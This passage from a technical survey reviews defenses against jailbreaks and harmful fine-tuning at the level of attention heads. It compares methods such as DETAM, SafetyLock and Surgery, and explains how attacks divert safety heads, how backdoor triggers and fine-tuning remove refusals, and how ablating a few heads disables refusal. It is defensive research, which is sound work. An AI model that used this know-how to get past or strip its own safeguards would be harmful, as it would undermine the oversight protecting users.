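and 0.31. At *T* = 0.2, the strongest setting in the adaptive test, the split is 88/12. The formula contains nothing about harm. If the harmful word has the 60%, it gains, and if the attack text has the 60%, the attack text gains.

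This method performs worst when an attack has already diverted a head. In the earlier example of such a head, sharpening at *T* = 0.5 cuts the weight on "poison" from 12% to about 2%, and the head's contribution to refusal falls from 0.39 to 0.06.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that the defense can work either way. If attention concentrates on the request, the model detects the harm and refuses. If it concentrates on the attack text, the model may not process the request well enough to produce a harmful answer to it. This is plausible, and an off-topic answer does count as a success for safety, but in the second case the defense no longer works by restoring refusal. The same failure to process a request properly could also affect a harmless question inside a long prompt. The researchers do not report how many of the failed attacks ended in a refusal and how many in an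 irrelevant answer. They also do not report the attention rate under sharpening, which they measured for the two older defenses and which would show directly whether attention had returned to the request.

The main test used only prompts made with GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking that had succeeded against the undefended models, so the attack success rate without a defense is 1.00.

| | Attention Sharpening | Token Highlighter | SmoothLLM |
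|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Sharpening stopped about half of these attacks on average, and only a quarter on Mistral. Even these figures may be slightly too high, because the models choose their words partly at random, so some prompts that worked once would fail on a second try without any defense. SmoothLLM stopped more attacks but did much more damage to ordinary answers, and it needs 20 runs of the model per prompt. GCG also succeeded less often when run directly against sharpened models than against undefended ones.

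The strongest argument for Attention Sharpening is that it requires almost no computation. Its results are weak evidence for the theory, because the defense could produce them without restoring any attention to the request.

### DETAM

A defense can avoid this ambiguity by choosing which words gain attention. *DETAM* (Li, Jiang and Wei, 2025) does this in a few selected heads.

To select the heads, they compare prompts on which the model resisted a jailbreak with prompts on which it gave in. For each head they take the average attention per token on the user's core request, *A*(*P*), and on the attack text, *A*(*T*), and compute

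$$S = \frac{A(P) - A(T)}{A(P)}$$

They subtract the average *S* over prompts where the defense failed from the average over prompts where it succeeded. Suppose a head gives each request token a weight of 0.02 and each attack token 0.01 when the defense succeeds, and the reverse when it fails. Then *S* is 0.5 for successes and −1 for failures, a difference of 1.5. The selection threshold was 0.1 for Llama-2-7b-chat and 0.03 for Vicuna-13B, a model fine-tuned from Llama-2 without a particular focus on safety.

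The preprint contradicts itself about which heads to select. The method is described as selecting heads whose difference is below the negative threshold, but the later analysis uses heads above the positive one. Only the second version makes sense, because it picks heads that attend more to the request when the model refuses. The score cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so a few prompts on which a head almost ignores the request can dominate the average.

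To find the request at inference, Li and colleagues first ask a language model to state the user's hidden intention in 20 tokens, adding three worked examples when the model is Llama-2-7b. They then locate the corresponding words in the prompt, a step they call span parsing but don't describe further. The system raises the selected heads' attention to those words while the model writes the first few tokens of its reply. Refusals usually begin within the first five tokens, so the model can write the rest as normal.

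It is unclear exactly how the system raises the attention. The printed formula multiplies entries of the attention mask by a factor β, set to 5. The model adds this mask, a table of numbers, to the query-key scores before the softmax. Its entries are normally zero where a token is allowed to attend and minus infinity where it is not. Multiplying these values by 5 leaves them unchanged, so the formula as printed would have no effect, but the results show that the actual program does have one. The text describes amplifying the request's positions by β and then normalizing. The most natural reading is that β multiplies each unnormalized weight at those positions, which is the same as adding ln β to the score.

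On that reading, if the request has 10% of a head's attention, its share becomes

$$\frac{5 \times 0.10}{5 \times 0.10 + 0.90} = \frac{0.50}{1.40} \approx 0.36$$

and the share of everything else falls from 90% to 64%. If the program instead added 5 to the score, the unnormalized weight would grow by a factor of *e*⁵, or about 148, and the request would take 94% of the attention. That would be a much more drastic intervention. Li and colleagues also tested different values of β, and their tests start at β = 1, the value that changes nothing if β is a multiplier, which slightly favors the milder reading.

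The diverted head shows how this differs from sharpening:

| | Weight on "poison" | Contribution to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.84 | 2.82 |
| Attack | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Attack, sharpened at *T* = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Attack, weight on "poison" multiplied by 5 | 0.40 | 1.28 |

Multiplying by 5 restores a bit less than half of the original contribution. Restoring all of it would take a factor of about 41. A defender may not need to restore all of it, since a model presumably refuses once the combined contribution from many heads is large enough.

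### What DETAM achieved

Li and colleagues tested the method on 100 kinds of misuse from JailbreakBench, each combined with five attacks. GCG, DSN and RS search for a suffix to add to the request, while DeepInception and ReNeLLM wrap the request in a story or another task. For Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, they used only RS, DeepInception and ReNeLLM. They also took 200 prompts from WildJailbreak, which is based on tactics real users have tried. In the attack success rates below, an answer counts as harmful if it contains none of the listed refusal phrases.

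| Model | Attacks | No defense | DETAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Five attacks | 46.0% | 1.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | Five attacks | 81.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Three attacks | 63.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Three attacks | 25% | 1.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | WildJailbreak | 18.5% | 10% |
| Vicuna-13B | WildJailbreak | 76.5% | 26.5% |

Results were similar when GPT-4o judged the answers and only those with the top harmfulness score counted as successful attacks. By that standard, the success rate over the five attacks fell from 31.8% to 0.8% on Llama-2 and from 61.6% to 2.2% on Vicuna. The best competing defense was SafeDecoding, which uses a specially trained copy of the model to raise the probability of safe wording. On Llama-2 it was practically as good as DETAM, with 9 successful attacks in 500 (1.8%) against DETAM's 6, as judged by refusal phrases. On Vicuna it was clearly worse, at 11.8%.

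These results are much stronger than those for sharpening, though the two studies used different prompts and judges. They also support the theory more directly, because the intervention increases attention to specific words and the model then refuses. DETAM was also tested against a backdoor, a trigger phrase planted in a model during training, which in this case switched off refusal. In a poisoned Llama-2, the trigger made every harmful request succeed. DETAM reduced the success rate to 8%, while two other defenses had no effect. The same intervention therefore works against both jailbreaks and planted triggers, which have little in common except that they add text that competes with the request.

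Still, the results show that extra attention on the request is enough to produce a refusal, not that the attacks worked by taking attention away. A model might also refuse because the extra attention makes a harmful phrase unnaturally prominent, however the attack worked, and DETAM did make Llama-2 refuse more harmless prompts.

Which heads are changed seems to matter less than which words receive more attention. When Li and colleagues raised attention to the request in Llama-3-8B, using heads they had selected on Llama-2, the success rate of RS fell from 96% to 4%. With randomly chosen heads, it still fell to 22%, so careful selection accounted for 18 points of the 92-point drop. Selection is still useful because changing each head risks making the text worse. When too many heads were changed, the model began to write incoherent strings, which the scoring counted as successful attacks because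 they contained no refusal phrases.

The study's figures on the number of heads are hard to use beyond this general trend. Loosening the threshold from 0.25 to 0.15, which includes more heads, lowered DSN's success rate on Llama-2 from 40% to 25%. Both rates are higher than the 18% in the main results for the same attack with no defense, so the two experiments must have differed in some other way.

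Li and colleagues attribute the loss of attention to the harmful request to a conflict between two aims of training. In their view, helpfulness requires a model to consider everything in a prompt, while safety requires it to focus on what the user really wants. They tested this by giving a model the same jailbreaks while instructing it to be either a "helpful" or a "safe" assistant. In the five most sensitive heads, the harmful request received much less attention under the "helpful" instruction. Changing one word in an instruction is weak evidence about training, but the result shows that attention to the request depends on more than the attack text.

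### Changing what the heads write

A defender can also act on what the heads write, after they have set their attention weights.

Arai, Shibahara and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Defense in LLM via Attention Head Analysis and Selective Intervention*, compare a harmful prompt that a model refuses with an adversarial version that it answers. They identify the heads whose activity influences whether the model refuses or answers, and interpolate those heads' internal representations between the two cases. For example, the midpoint between a refusing output of (0, 4) and an attacked output of (2, 0) is (1, 2). On Llama-2-7b-chat, this intervention lowered the average attack success rate from 39.3% to 1.1% across attacks including GCG and AutoDAN.

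That effect is about as large as DETAM's on the same model. It is less specific evidence for attention slipping, because moving a head's output toward its refusing state undoes whatever the attack did to the head, whether it diverted the attention or altered the information being copied. This breadth helps a defender, but the defender has to know what the refusing state would have been for a prompt that arrives already disguised. They could store a typical state in advance, which risks pushing harmless prompts toward refusal too, or reconstruct the plain request each time, which again requires finding it.

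Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, take the opposite approach and weaken the strongest signals. GCG suffixes work largely through the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt, where the suffix crowds out the instruction. The defense takes all contributions from user input tokens to those formatting tokens, across all heads, and multiplies the 1% with the highest attention weights by 0.1. This does not require identifying which tokens belong to the attack.

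The researchers tested this on 1,500 GCG prompts, with a mix that gave each undefended model a success rate of about 60%.

| Model | No defense | Strongest 1% suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% |

Suppression reduced ordinary performance only slightly, so against suffix attacks it is a serious alternative to finding the request. It might do little against a role-play prompt, whose influence is probably spread over more of the text, and Ben-Tov and colleagues leave other kinds of attack to future work. Suppression could also weaken refusals of plain harmful requests, because the strongest signals in those may come from the harmful words themselves, as with "poison" in the toy example.

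The result also suggests that lost attention is probably only part of how the attack works. Suppression takes place after the softmax, so it shrinks the suffix's contribution without giving the freed attention to any other token. In the example of the diverted head, the added token had a value of zero, so shrinking its contribution would change nothing. Suppression does work on real suffixes, so part of their effect must come from the information that the heads copy from them. Yin and colleagues found something similar when they traced the scores of suppressed heads to the added text.

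### Restoring attention before sounding an alarm

*Unified defense for large language models against jailbreak and fine-tuning attacks* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents the three-stage shield framework (TSSF), which is intended for models used in education. TSSF combines attention restoration with the kind of detector described in the previous section.

Yi and colleagues found evidence that a detector may need the model's attention restored to the harmful request. They examined the model's internal state at the last token of the user's instruction under two kinds of attack. With ArtPrompt, which disguises the telltale words but keeps the prompt about the same length, the state resembled that of a refused harmful request even when the attack succeeded. With PAIR, it mostly resembled that of an accepted harmless request. The researchers attribute the difference to PAIR's longer prompts,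 which spread the model's attention more thinly. The two attacks differ in many other ways, so prompt length is only one possible explanation. Still, some attacks seem to weaken the internal sign of harm along with the refusal, so a detector alone may miss them.

The first stage of TSSF is called attention realignment, although it does not change attention weights directly. It measures how strongly each token affects the probability that the model will begin its response with a stock phrase of agreement. It then takes the tokens with the largest effect, about 20% of the prompt for Qwen3-8B, and multiplies their embeddings by 0.1. This procedure is essentially Token Highlighter. The aim is to reduce the attack text's influence so that the harmful request stands out again. However, a harmful word could also be among these tokens, and the method would then weaken part of the request it is meant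 to expose.

In the second stage, linear classifiers at a few layers predict whether the instruction is harmful. In the third, instructions classified as harmful pass through a modified feed-forward layer trained to produce refusals.

On Qwen3-8B, TSSF reduced the attack success rate from 75.97% to 11.17%, averaged over eight attacks and the plain harmful requests. The paper's text gives a rate of 0% for two of the attacks, Cipher and RandomSearch, but its results table gives 36.22% and 13.60%. The table's figures are more reliable because they produce the reported average. TSSF was less effective on InnoSpark-7B, a model built for education, where the average fell from 77.59% to 35.59%.

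Most of the protection seems to come from the classifiers and the modified layer. Removing the realignment stage raised jailbreak success by at least 10%, so the stage helps, but it accounts for a small part of the total reduction on Qwen. TSSF therefore provides stronger evidence that the two approaches can be combined than that restoring attention is enough by itself.

### Finding the harmful words

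DETAM produced the most convincing results of the methods that change attention weights, but it depends on finding the harmful request. If its search picks the wrong words, the defense helps the attacker. For example, if the request and an innocent passage each have 10% of a head's attention and the system multiplies the passage's weight by 5, the request's share falls to about 7%.

Under these assumptions, a search that finds roughly the right region gets most of the benefit, and only a complete miss does harm. If the search catches words that account for half of the request's attention, the whole request's share of attention rises from 10% to 25%, compared with 36% for an exact match. If it catches the whole request plus an irrelevant passage with another 10%, the request's share rises to 28%.

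For every prompt, DETAM's search summarizes what the user seems to want without judging whether it is harmful, and leaves that decision to the model, which still receives the entire prompt. This is the best answer to the obvious objection that a defender who can find the harmful words could simply refuse instead of adjusting attention. Summarizing a request is easier than judging it, and a mistake about a harmless prompt usually just emphasizes other harmless words. There is some evidence that adjusting attention improves the defense. In Li and colleagues' tests, attack success rates were 1.2% on Llama-2 and 4.0% on Vicuna with DETAM, against 18.8% and 22.0% with BackTranslation, a defense that reconstructs the request in plain words and checks whether the model refuses it. However, BackTranslation works from the model's answer rather than the prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the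 effect of adjusting attention.

Restoring attention is harder for some attacks because they contain no single harmful passage. GCG and many-shot jailbreaking leave the request intact, but PAIR rewrites it, often as a story whose sentences are harmless individually but harmful together. Raising attention to any one phrase may then achieve little. The attention rate has the same limitation because it assumes that a fixed set of tokens makes up the request.

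This may be why DETAM did worse on WildJailbreak. On Vicuna, about 5% of the originally successful attacks from the five standard methods still got through, compared with about 35% of those from WildJailbreak. The standard methods insert a known request into a template or join it to a suffix, which is the structure DETAM assumes. WildJailbreak prompts are more varied, and the model that looks for the intention also has to read the attack text, which may mislead it. But the choice of heads could equally explain the result, because Li and colleagues selected them by comparing attention to the request with attention to the attack text, and that comparison may not carry over to unfamiliar prompts.

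Li and colleagues do not report how often the search found the right words. They know the original request for the five standard attacks, so they could run DETAM once with the words it finds and once with the right words. Any difference in attack success would be due to the search, and the attacks that still succeeded with the right words would be ones that extra attention cannot stop.

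## The case for shielding safety heads during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can unintentionally remove a model's refusals. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Afterward the model answered 94% of a set of plain harmful requests.

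If refusal depends on a few heads, a developer might preserve it during fine-tuning by protecting those heads and letting the rest of the model change. The best reason to try this is that Zhou and colleagues removed most of the same model's refusals by ablating one head. Protecting 50 heads would also leave more than 98% of the model's 6.7 billion parameters trainable, because each head's query, key, value and output matrices hold only about 2.1 million.

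A developer can freeze the heads' parameters during fine-tuning, penalize changes to those parameters or to the heads' attention patterns, or restore the heads afterward. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) sorts existing methods similarly, though many of them protect single weights or whole layers instead of heads.

### Freezing

Fine-tuning adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the loss, or error, on the new data. Freezing blocks that adjustment for selected parameters:

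$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(1 - m) \odot \nabla L(\theta)$$

θ stands for the model's parameters, η for the learning rate and *L* for the loss. The mask *m* is 1 for every frozen parameter and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. To freeze a head, the developer sets *m* to 1 for every entry in the head's four matrices.

Freezing keeps the head's matrices the same, but its output can still change because its inputs come from earlier layers that are still training. In the toy example, suppose a change in an earlier layer lowers the match between the query and "poison" from 6 to 2. The head's contribution to refusal then falls from 2.82 to 1.79, even though its weights are unchanged. Later layers can also write against the refusal direction and cancel the head's contribution. Freezing therefore relies on the rest of the network to keep supplying the head with the same information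 and using its output in the same way.

### Penalizing changes

A penalty allows a protected head to change, but only if the change helps enough with the new task. In its simplest form, the developer minimizes

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{h \in S} \lVert \theta_h - \theta_h^{0} \rVert^2$$

where *S* is the set of protected heads, θₕ⁰ contains a head's original parameters and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The assumption is the same as for freezing, since the penalty also leaves the head's inputs free to change.

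A penalty on attention patterns is less exposed to this problem because it acts on what the head does with its inputs. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, built one around attention sinks, which are tokens that take a disproportionate share of a head's attention, most often the first token of the text. They define a head's sink value α as the average attention weight that the other tokens give to the sink. For each head, they compare this value on harmful prompts followed by harmful answers with its value on harmful prompts followed by refusals:

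$$d_h = \alpha_h(\text{harmful answers}) - \alpha_h(\text{refusals})$$

Surgery adds a penalty for every head where this difference is positive:

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{|H|} \sum_{h \in H} \max(0, d_h)$$

*H* is the set of all heads, and λ is 300 in the main tests. If a head's sink value is 0.40 with harmful answers and 0.30 with refusals, the difference of 0.10 adds about 0.03 to the loss in a model with 1,024 heads. If the two values are reversed, the head adds nothing.

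The link between sinks and safety is mostly a correlation. When Liu and colleagues raised the share of harmful examples in the training data from 0 to 50%, the number of heads with a positive difference rose only slightly, from 553 to 580. They also zeroed heads of each type and concluded that the positive ones promote harmful answers, but one passage of the paper reports the opposite result.

The penalty itself works well. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples, mostly from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and measured how often it gave unsafe answers to new harmful prompts. When 10% of the training examples were harmful, the rate was 27.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.9% with Surgery. The best of six older defenses, Lisa, which limits how far the whole model drifts from its original state, had a rate of 14.8%. With no harmful examples, the rates were 15.1% after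 ordinary fine-tuning, 5.5% with Surgery and 11.3% with Lisa. Surgery's math accuracy was 68.5% when 10% of the examples were harmful, close to Lisa's 69.5%.

These figures somewhat overstate how well Surgery works, because its penalty uses harmful examples from the same collection as the attack. But its rates were also well below those of the next-best defense on two other sets of harmful prompts, HarmBench (9.5% against 20.8%) and SorryBench (13.0% against 22.5%).

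Surgery may add safety as well as preserve it. At a tenth of the usual learning rate, 14.8% of answers were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 1.5% after Surgery. A rate that low probably leaves the model close to its original state, which suggests that Surgery made it safer than it was before fine-tuning. The penalty also covers every head, and more than 96% of them shifted in the intended direction. These results are good evidence that constraining attention during fine-tuning can help, but they do not show that protecting a few heads would be enough.

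### SafetyLock

Restoration repairs the model after fine-tuning, without changing the fine-tuning itself. *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents SafetyLock, the main example at the level of attention heads.

The method starts with the original model. Zhu and colleagues ran it on questions paired with a safe and an unsafe answer, and trained a linear probe on each head to distinguish the two. They kept the heads with the most accurate probes, 24 of the 1,024 in Llama-3-8B and 48 of the 5,120 in Llama-3-70B. For each of these heads, they computed a safety direction, the average difference between its activations *x* on the last *r* tokens of the safe and unsafe answers:

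$$\theta_h = \frac{1}{Nr} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{r} \left( x_{h}^{\text{safe},i,j} - x_{h}^{\text{unsafe},i,j} \right)$$

SafetyLock then adds a multiple of this direction to the same head in the fine-tuned model, just before the output matrix:

$$\tilde{x}_h = x_h + \alpha\, \sigma_h \theta_h$$

Here σₕ measures how much the head's activations normally vary along the direction, and α sets the strength. The added vector is the same for every token and prompt, so a developer can also store its effect permanently in the layer's bias, a constant that the layer adds to its output. Computing the directions takes 2 to 10 minutes for each original model, and installing them in a fine-tuned copy takes less than 0.01 seconds.

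SafetyLock adds a vector to the heads' outputs rather than returning the heads to their original state. Suppose that the added vector is (−0.4, 1.0) after passing through the output matrix. It then raises the weakened toy head's contribution from 1.79 to 2.35, but it adds the same 0.56 when the prompt is harmless. The vector must therefore be strong enough to restore refusals of harmful requests but too weak to cause many refusals of harmless ones. Zhu and colleagues seem to have found such a vector, since the share of 500 ordinary prompts that received a normal response fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%.

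The SafetyLock paper tested fine-tuning on openly harmful answers, on ten "identity shifting" examples that look innocent but weaken refusal, and on 50,000 harmless examples from Alpaca. The table shows the share of 330 harmful prompts whose answers GPT-4 gave the highest harmfulness score, without and with SafetyLock.

| | Harmful data | Identity shifting | Harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 70.0% → 3.3% | 53.3% → 1.2% | 54.2% → 0.03% |
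| Llama-3-70B | 45.8% → 3.6% | 15.6% → 5.6% | 30.6% → 5.2% |
| Mistral-Large-2 (123B) | 85.5% → 1.5% | 92.1% → 0% | 49.1% → 5.2% |

The 0.03% is presumably a mistake, since one answer out of 330 would be 0.3%. The reductions are still very large, and they held up when the researchers increased the harmful training data to 10,000 examples. With that much data, the attack success rate on a second set of harmful prompts was 62.3% without SafetyLock and 3.5% with it. The method also blocked most jailbreaks against a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, lowering DeepInception's success rate from 98% to 2% and PAIR's from 70% to 14%.

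SafetyLock cut the rate of harmful answers in Llama-3-8B from 70% to about 15% by changing six heads, and the gains leveled off at around 24 heads. This shows that a developer can steer a model back to refusal through a small number of heads, but it is weaker evidence that refusal originates in them, since they may simply be convenient places to intervene. Wei and colleagues trained similar probes on Llama-2-7B-chat, and the probes for more than half of the heads distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Removing the best-scoring heads also disabled refusal less efficiently than removing individual weights chosen for their effect on safety.

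Retraining on safety data after fine-tuning worked just as well as SafetyLock. It brought the average harmfulness score to 1.03 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.04 for SafetyLock, but it took 779 seconds per model. SafetyLock's advantage is its speed, which matters most to a provider with thousands of fine-tuned models.

Other restoration methods change the weights. SafeLoRA is for models fine-tuned with LoRA, a technique that trains a small update Δ*W* and leaves the original weights alone. As *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes it, SafeLoRA projects the update onto a subspace associated with safety if the update and its projection are too dissimilar:

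$$\Delta W' = \begin{cases} P\,\Delta W & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(\Delta W, P\,\Delta W) < \tau \\ \Delta W & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*P* is the projection and τ is the threshold. The rule assumes that the part of the update outside the subspace does the damage, which seems to be true only sometimes. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) found that SafeLoRA lowered the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 4.9% in a Gemma-2 model trained on math, but only from 16.1% to 14.8% in a Llama-2 model trained on medical questions.

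### What fine-tuning does to the heads

SafetyLock uses directions from the original model, so it assumes that fine-tuning leaves those directions roughly unchanged and that the same heads still matter. To check, Zhu and colleagues examined the head with the most accurate probe in Llama-3-8B. Its activations on safe and unsafe answers formed separate clusters, and the difference between the clusters stayed almost the same after all three kinds of fine-tuning.

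This finding covers only one head, but it favors restoration over shielding. If a head still separates safe from unsafe answers after the model has stopped refusing, fine-tuning must have weakened refusal in some other way, and protecting that head would have achieved little.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found something similar in heads that support refusal. They studied Qwen3 models, which can reason at length before answering or skip the reasoning. Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 22.9% of harmful requests with reasoning on and 15.4% with it off. When reasoning is off, the prompt includes an empty reasoning section, and certain heads shift their strongest attention to it as the reply begins. The most influential of these refusal heads are in the lower layers. Ablating them weakened the model's internal refusal signal, measured with a refusal direction, more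 than ablating the same number of random heads. The researchers did not count actual refusals in this test.

Fine-tuning eight models on GSM8K raised their rate of harmful answers by 5.3 percentage points on average, and by 8.7 points in Qwen3-4B. Training on the same short stories from GSM8K, but with questions that required only copying a phrase, left the average almost unchanged. The increase therefore seems to come from learning to reason rather than from exposure to new text.

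The attention patterns of Qwen3-4B's refusal heads hardly changed. Among the quarter of heads that shifted their attention most often, the share of prompts on which they did so fell by 0.8%. Yet the average refusal score at the empty reasoning section, measured in the later layers, fell by 44%, from 0.336 to 0.188. A penalty on these heads' attention patterns would have had almost nothing to correct. What the heads copy may still have changed, because the training also updated the attention layers.

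Yan and colleagues looked for the cause in the feed-forward networks. Switching off the neurons most closely tied to refusal raised the rate of harmful answers by 13.3 points on average. It also lowered math accuracy by 18.2 points, while switching off random neurons lowered it by 7.3 points. If refusal and math rely on the same neurons, a developer cannot freeze them without making math harder to learn.

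Two studies also suggest that the refusal signal remains after harmless fine-tuning. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) traces how strongly each layer favors refusing and complying. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal signal still grows through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal rises earlier and ends higher. The largest safety-specific changes are in the output matrices of the last feed-forward networks. *DataShield* (2026) finds that fine-tuned models still clearly separate harmful from harmless prompts, and attributes the loss of safety to a greater tendency to comply. However, Yan and colleagues saw some loss of that separation in Qwen3-4B, so how well it persists may depend on the model or the training data.

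A small calculation shows how a model can stop refusing while its refusal signal remains intact. Suppose that a model chooses between refusing, with a score of 3, and complying, with a score of 1. The softmax function gives refusal a probability of

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + e^1} \approx 0.88$$

If fine-tuning raises the score for complying to 5 and leaves the score for refusing at 3, the probability of refusal drops to 0.12. Even perfectly protecting every head that contributes to the refusal score would not prevent this drop.

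### Tests of freezing

The best-known evidence against freezing comes from Wei and colleagues. They began by finding the weights on which refusal depends. For each weight *w*, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the loss on examples of safe refusals:

$$I(w) = \left| w \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \right|$$

They then excluded weights that also scored highly on ordinary tasks. Removing less than 3% of the weights in Llama-2-7B-chat made it answer nearly all harmful requests in their tests, while its average accuracy on six standard benchmarks fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. The method had therefore found weights that are necessary for refusal but mostly unnecessary for general ability.

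Next they froze increasing shares of the safety-critical weights and fine-tuned the model on Alpaca. The table shows the share of plain harmful requests that the model answered afterward.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

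Freezing helped when there were only 10 training examples, but not much unless a large share of the weights was frozen. With 100 examples, freezing two-thirds of the weights had almost no protective effect.

The two experiments are compatible because they test different things. Removing weights shows that refusal needs them, whereas freezing protects refusal only if those weights are sufficient for it, whatever happens elsewhere. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism, and the arithmetic of training makes this plausible. For a small step, the loss on the new data falls by about

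$$\eta \sum_{k \,\text{not frozen}} \left( \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_k} \right)^2$$

Freezing a weight removes its contribution to training, but training continues as long as other weights can change. With two-thirds of this model frozen, fine-tuning can still adjust more than two billion weights to make the model comply with harmful requests.

Kim and colleagues' results are more favorable to freezing. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K and averaged the attack success rate over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak.

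| Protection during fine-tuning | Attack success rate | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| SN-Tune, which freezes safety neurons | 27.2% | 39.0% |
| Freezing neurons selected by Wei and colleagues' method | 15.8% | 40.3% |
| Freezing the weights most important to safety | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| WSR-Tune | 6.9% | 39.0% |

The attack success rate fell by more than half or rose, depending on how the researchers chose what to freeze. These results may differ from those of Wei and colleagues because of the training data. Alpaca teaches a model to follow all kinds of instructions, which probably encourages compliance much more than math problems do.

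WSR-Tune, Kim and colleagues' own method, changes the coordinates before freezing. They argue that safety depends on directions that run across many weights, so that freezing some of the weights leaves the others free to alter the direction. Suppose that two weights are both 3 and that safety depends on their sum. If a developer freezes one and training moves the other to −3, the sum falls from 6 to 0. WSR-Tune rewrites the weights so that a quantity like the sum becomes a single number, which it can freeze while the difference between the weights stays free to change. It finds suitable coordinates from the model's activations on harmful prompts with safe refusals:

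$$H H^\top = U \Sigma U^\top, \qquad \tilde{W} = W U$$

Each column of *H* is the activation for one token, and the columns of *U* are the directions along which these activations vary most, in descending order. The method then freezes the entries of the rewritten matrix that most affect the loss on safe refusals, usually the top 10%. This is probably a better way to protect what a layer already does, but fine-tuning could still create new pathways through the unfrozen entries.

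Shielding heads could run into the same difficulty. If refusal depends on the combined output of many heads, fine-tuning can still change that output through the heads left unshielded. Huang and colleagues propose training that spreads refusal over more heads, which would make shielding only a few even less useful.

Few experiments, however, have targeted individual heads. Wei and colleagues and Kim and colleagues froze weights throughout the model, Surgery constrains all heads at once, and SafetyLock acts only after training. A direct test would freeze the heads that matter most in ablation, freeze an equal number of random heads in a second copy, and fine-tune both on the same harmless data. It should also record the frozen heads' outputs. If these stayed the same while refusals disappeared, the model would have learned to bypass the heads. If they changed, the cause would be in the layers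 that feed the heads, and a penalty on the outputs might work where freezing had failed.

### Accidental and deliberate loss of safety

Shielding is most promising when fine-tuning weakens safety by accident. A company that trains a model on math problems doesn't want the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and will leave a defense on if the model still learns the task. The company also has few simpler options. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that toxicity detectors can remove openly harmful examples from the training data but tend to miss harmless-looking examples that weaken safety. Surgery's result on clean data and SafetyLock's on Alpaca are the most relevant evidence for this case, and both are encouraging.

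A customer of a fine-tuning service may upload harmful examples on purpose. Liu and colleagues designed Surgery for this case and assume the provider cannot separate the harmful examples from the rest. The provider can still impose a training penalty that the customer cannot remove, or apply SafetyLock after the customer's last training step, as Zhu and colleagues did in their tests.

An attacker who holds the weights has no reason to use the mask or the penalty. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that someone with access to the weights or activations could also reverse SafetyLock. Even a freeze the attacker could not lift would offer little protection if other models behave like Llama-2-7B-chat, which lost most of its refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples with two-thirds of its weights frozen.

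## The case for spreading refusal across more heads

Freezing, penalizing or repairing a few safety heads leaves a model dependent on them. If a prompt or an edit to the weights disables those heads, nothing else takes over. Some researchers therefore argue that safety training should control how many heads, and which ones, carry refusal. Huang and colleagues make the main case for using more heads. They compare the problem to an earlier finding that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, so an attack that gets past them meets little further resistance.

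### Ranking and removing heads

Huang and colleagues score each head by the absolute value of its projection onto the refusal direction at the last token of a harmful prompt. They rank the heads separately for each prompt, switch off the top *n*, and use the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B to judge the model's answers to 50 harmful requests. In Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen and Qwen-2 models of seven to eight billion parameters, switching off even a moderate number of heads greatly increased the share of harmful answers. For example, with 20 heads switched off, Qwen answered a request it had previously refused. Llama-2 and Qwen-2 did the same with 40 heads off, and Llama-3 with 50, which amounts to 2% to 5% of the heads in each model.

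The 50 heads removed vary from prompt to prompt because the ranking does, but they overlap a lot. In Llama-2, at least four heads were in the top 50 for every prompt. Most of the top heads were in the middle and upper layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues had found safety heads mainly in the early layers.

Larger ablations are harder to interpret. With about 200 heads removed, the models wrote very short or incoherent text. In 4% of cases with 100 heads removed and 46% with 200, Qwen replied that it was not sure what the user meant. The researchers attribute these replies to confusion rather than recovered safety, but a classifier that looks only for harmful content would count them as safe.

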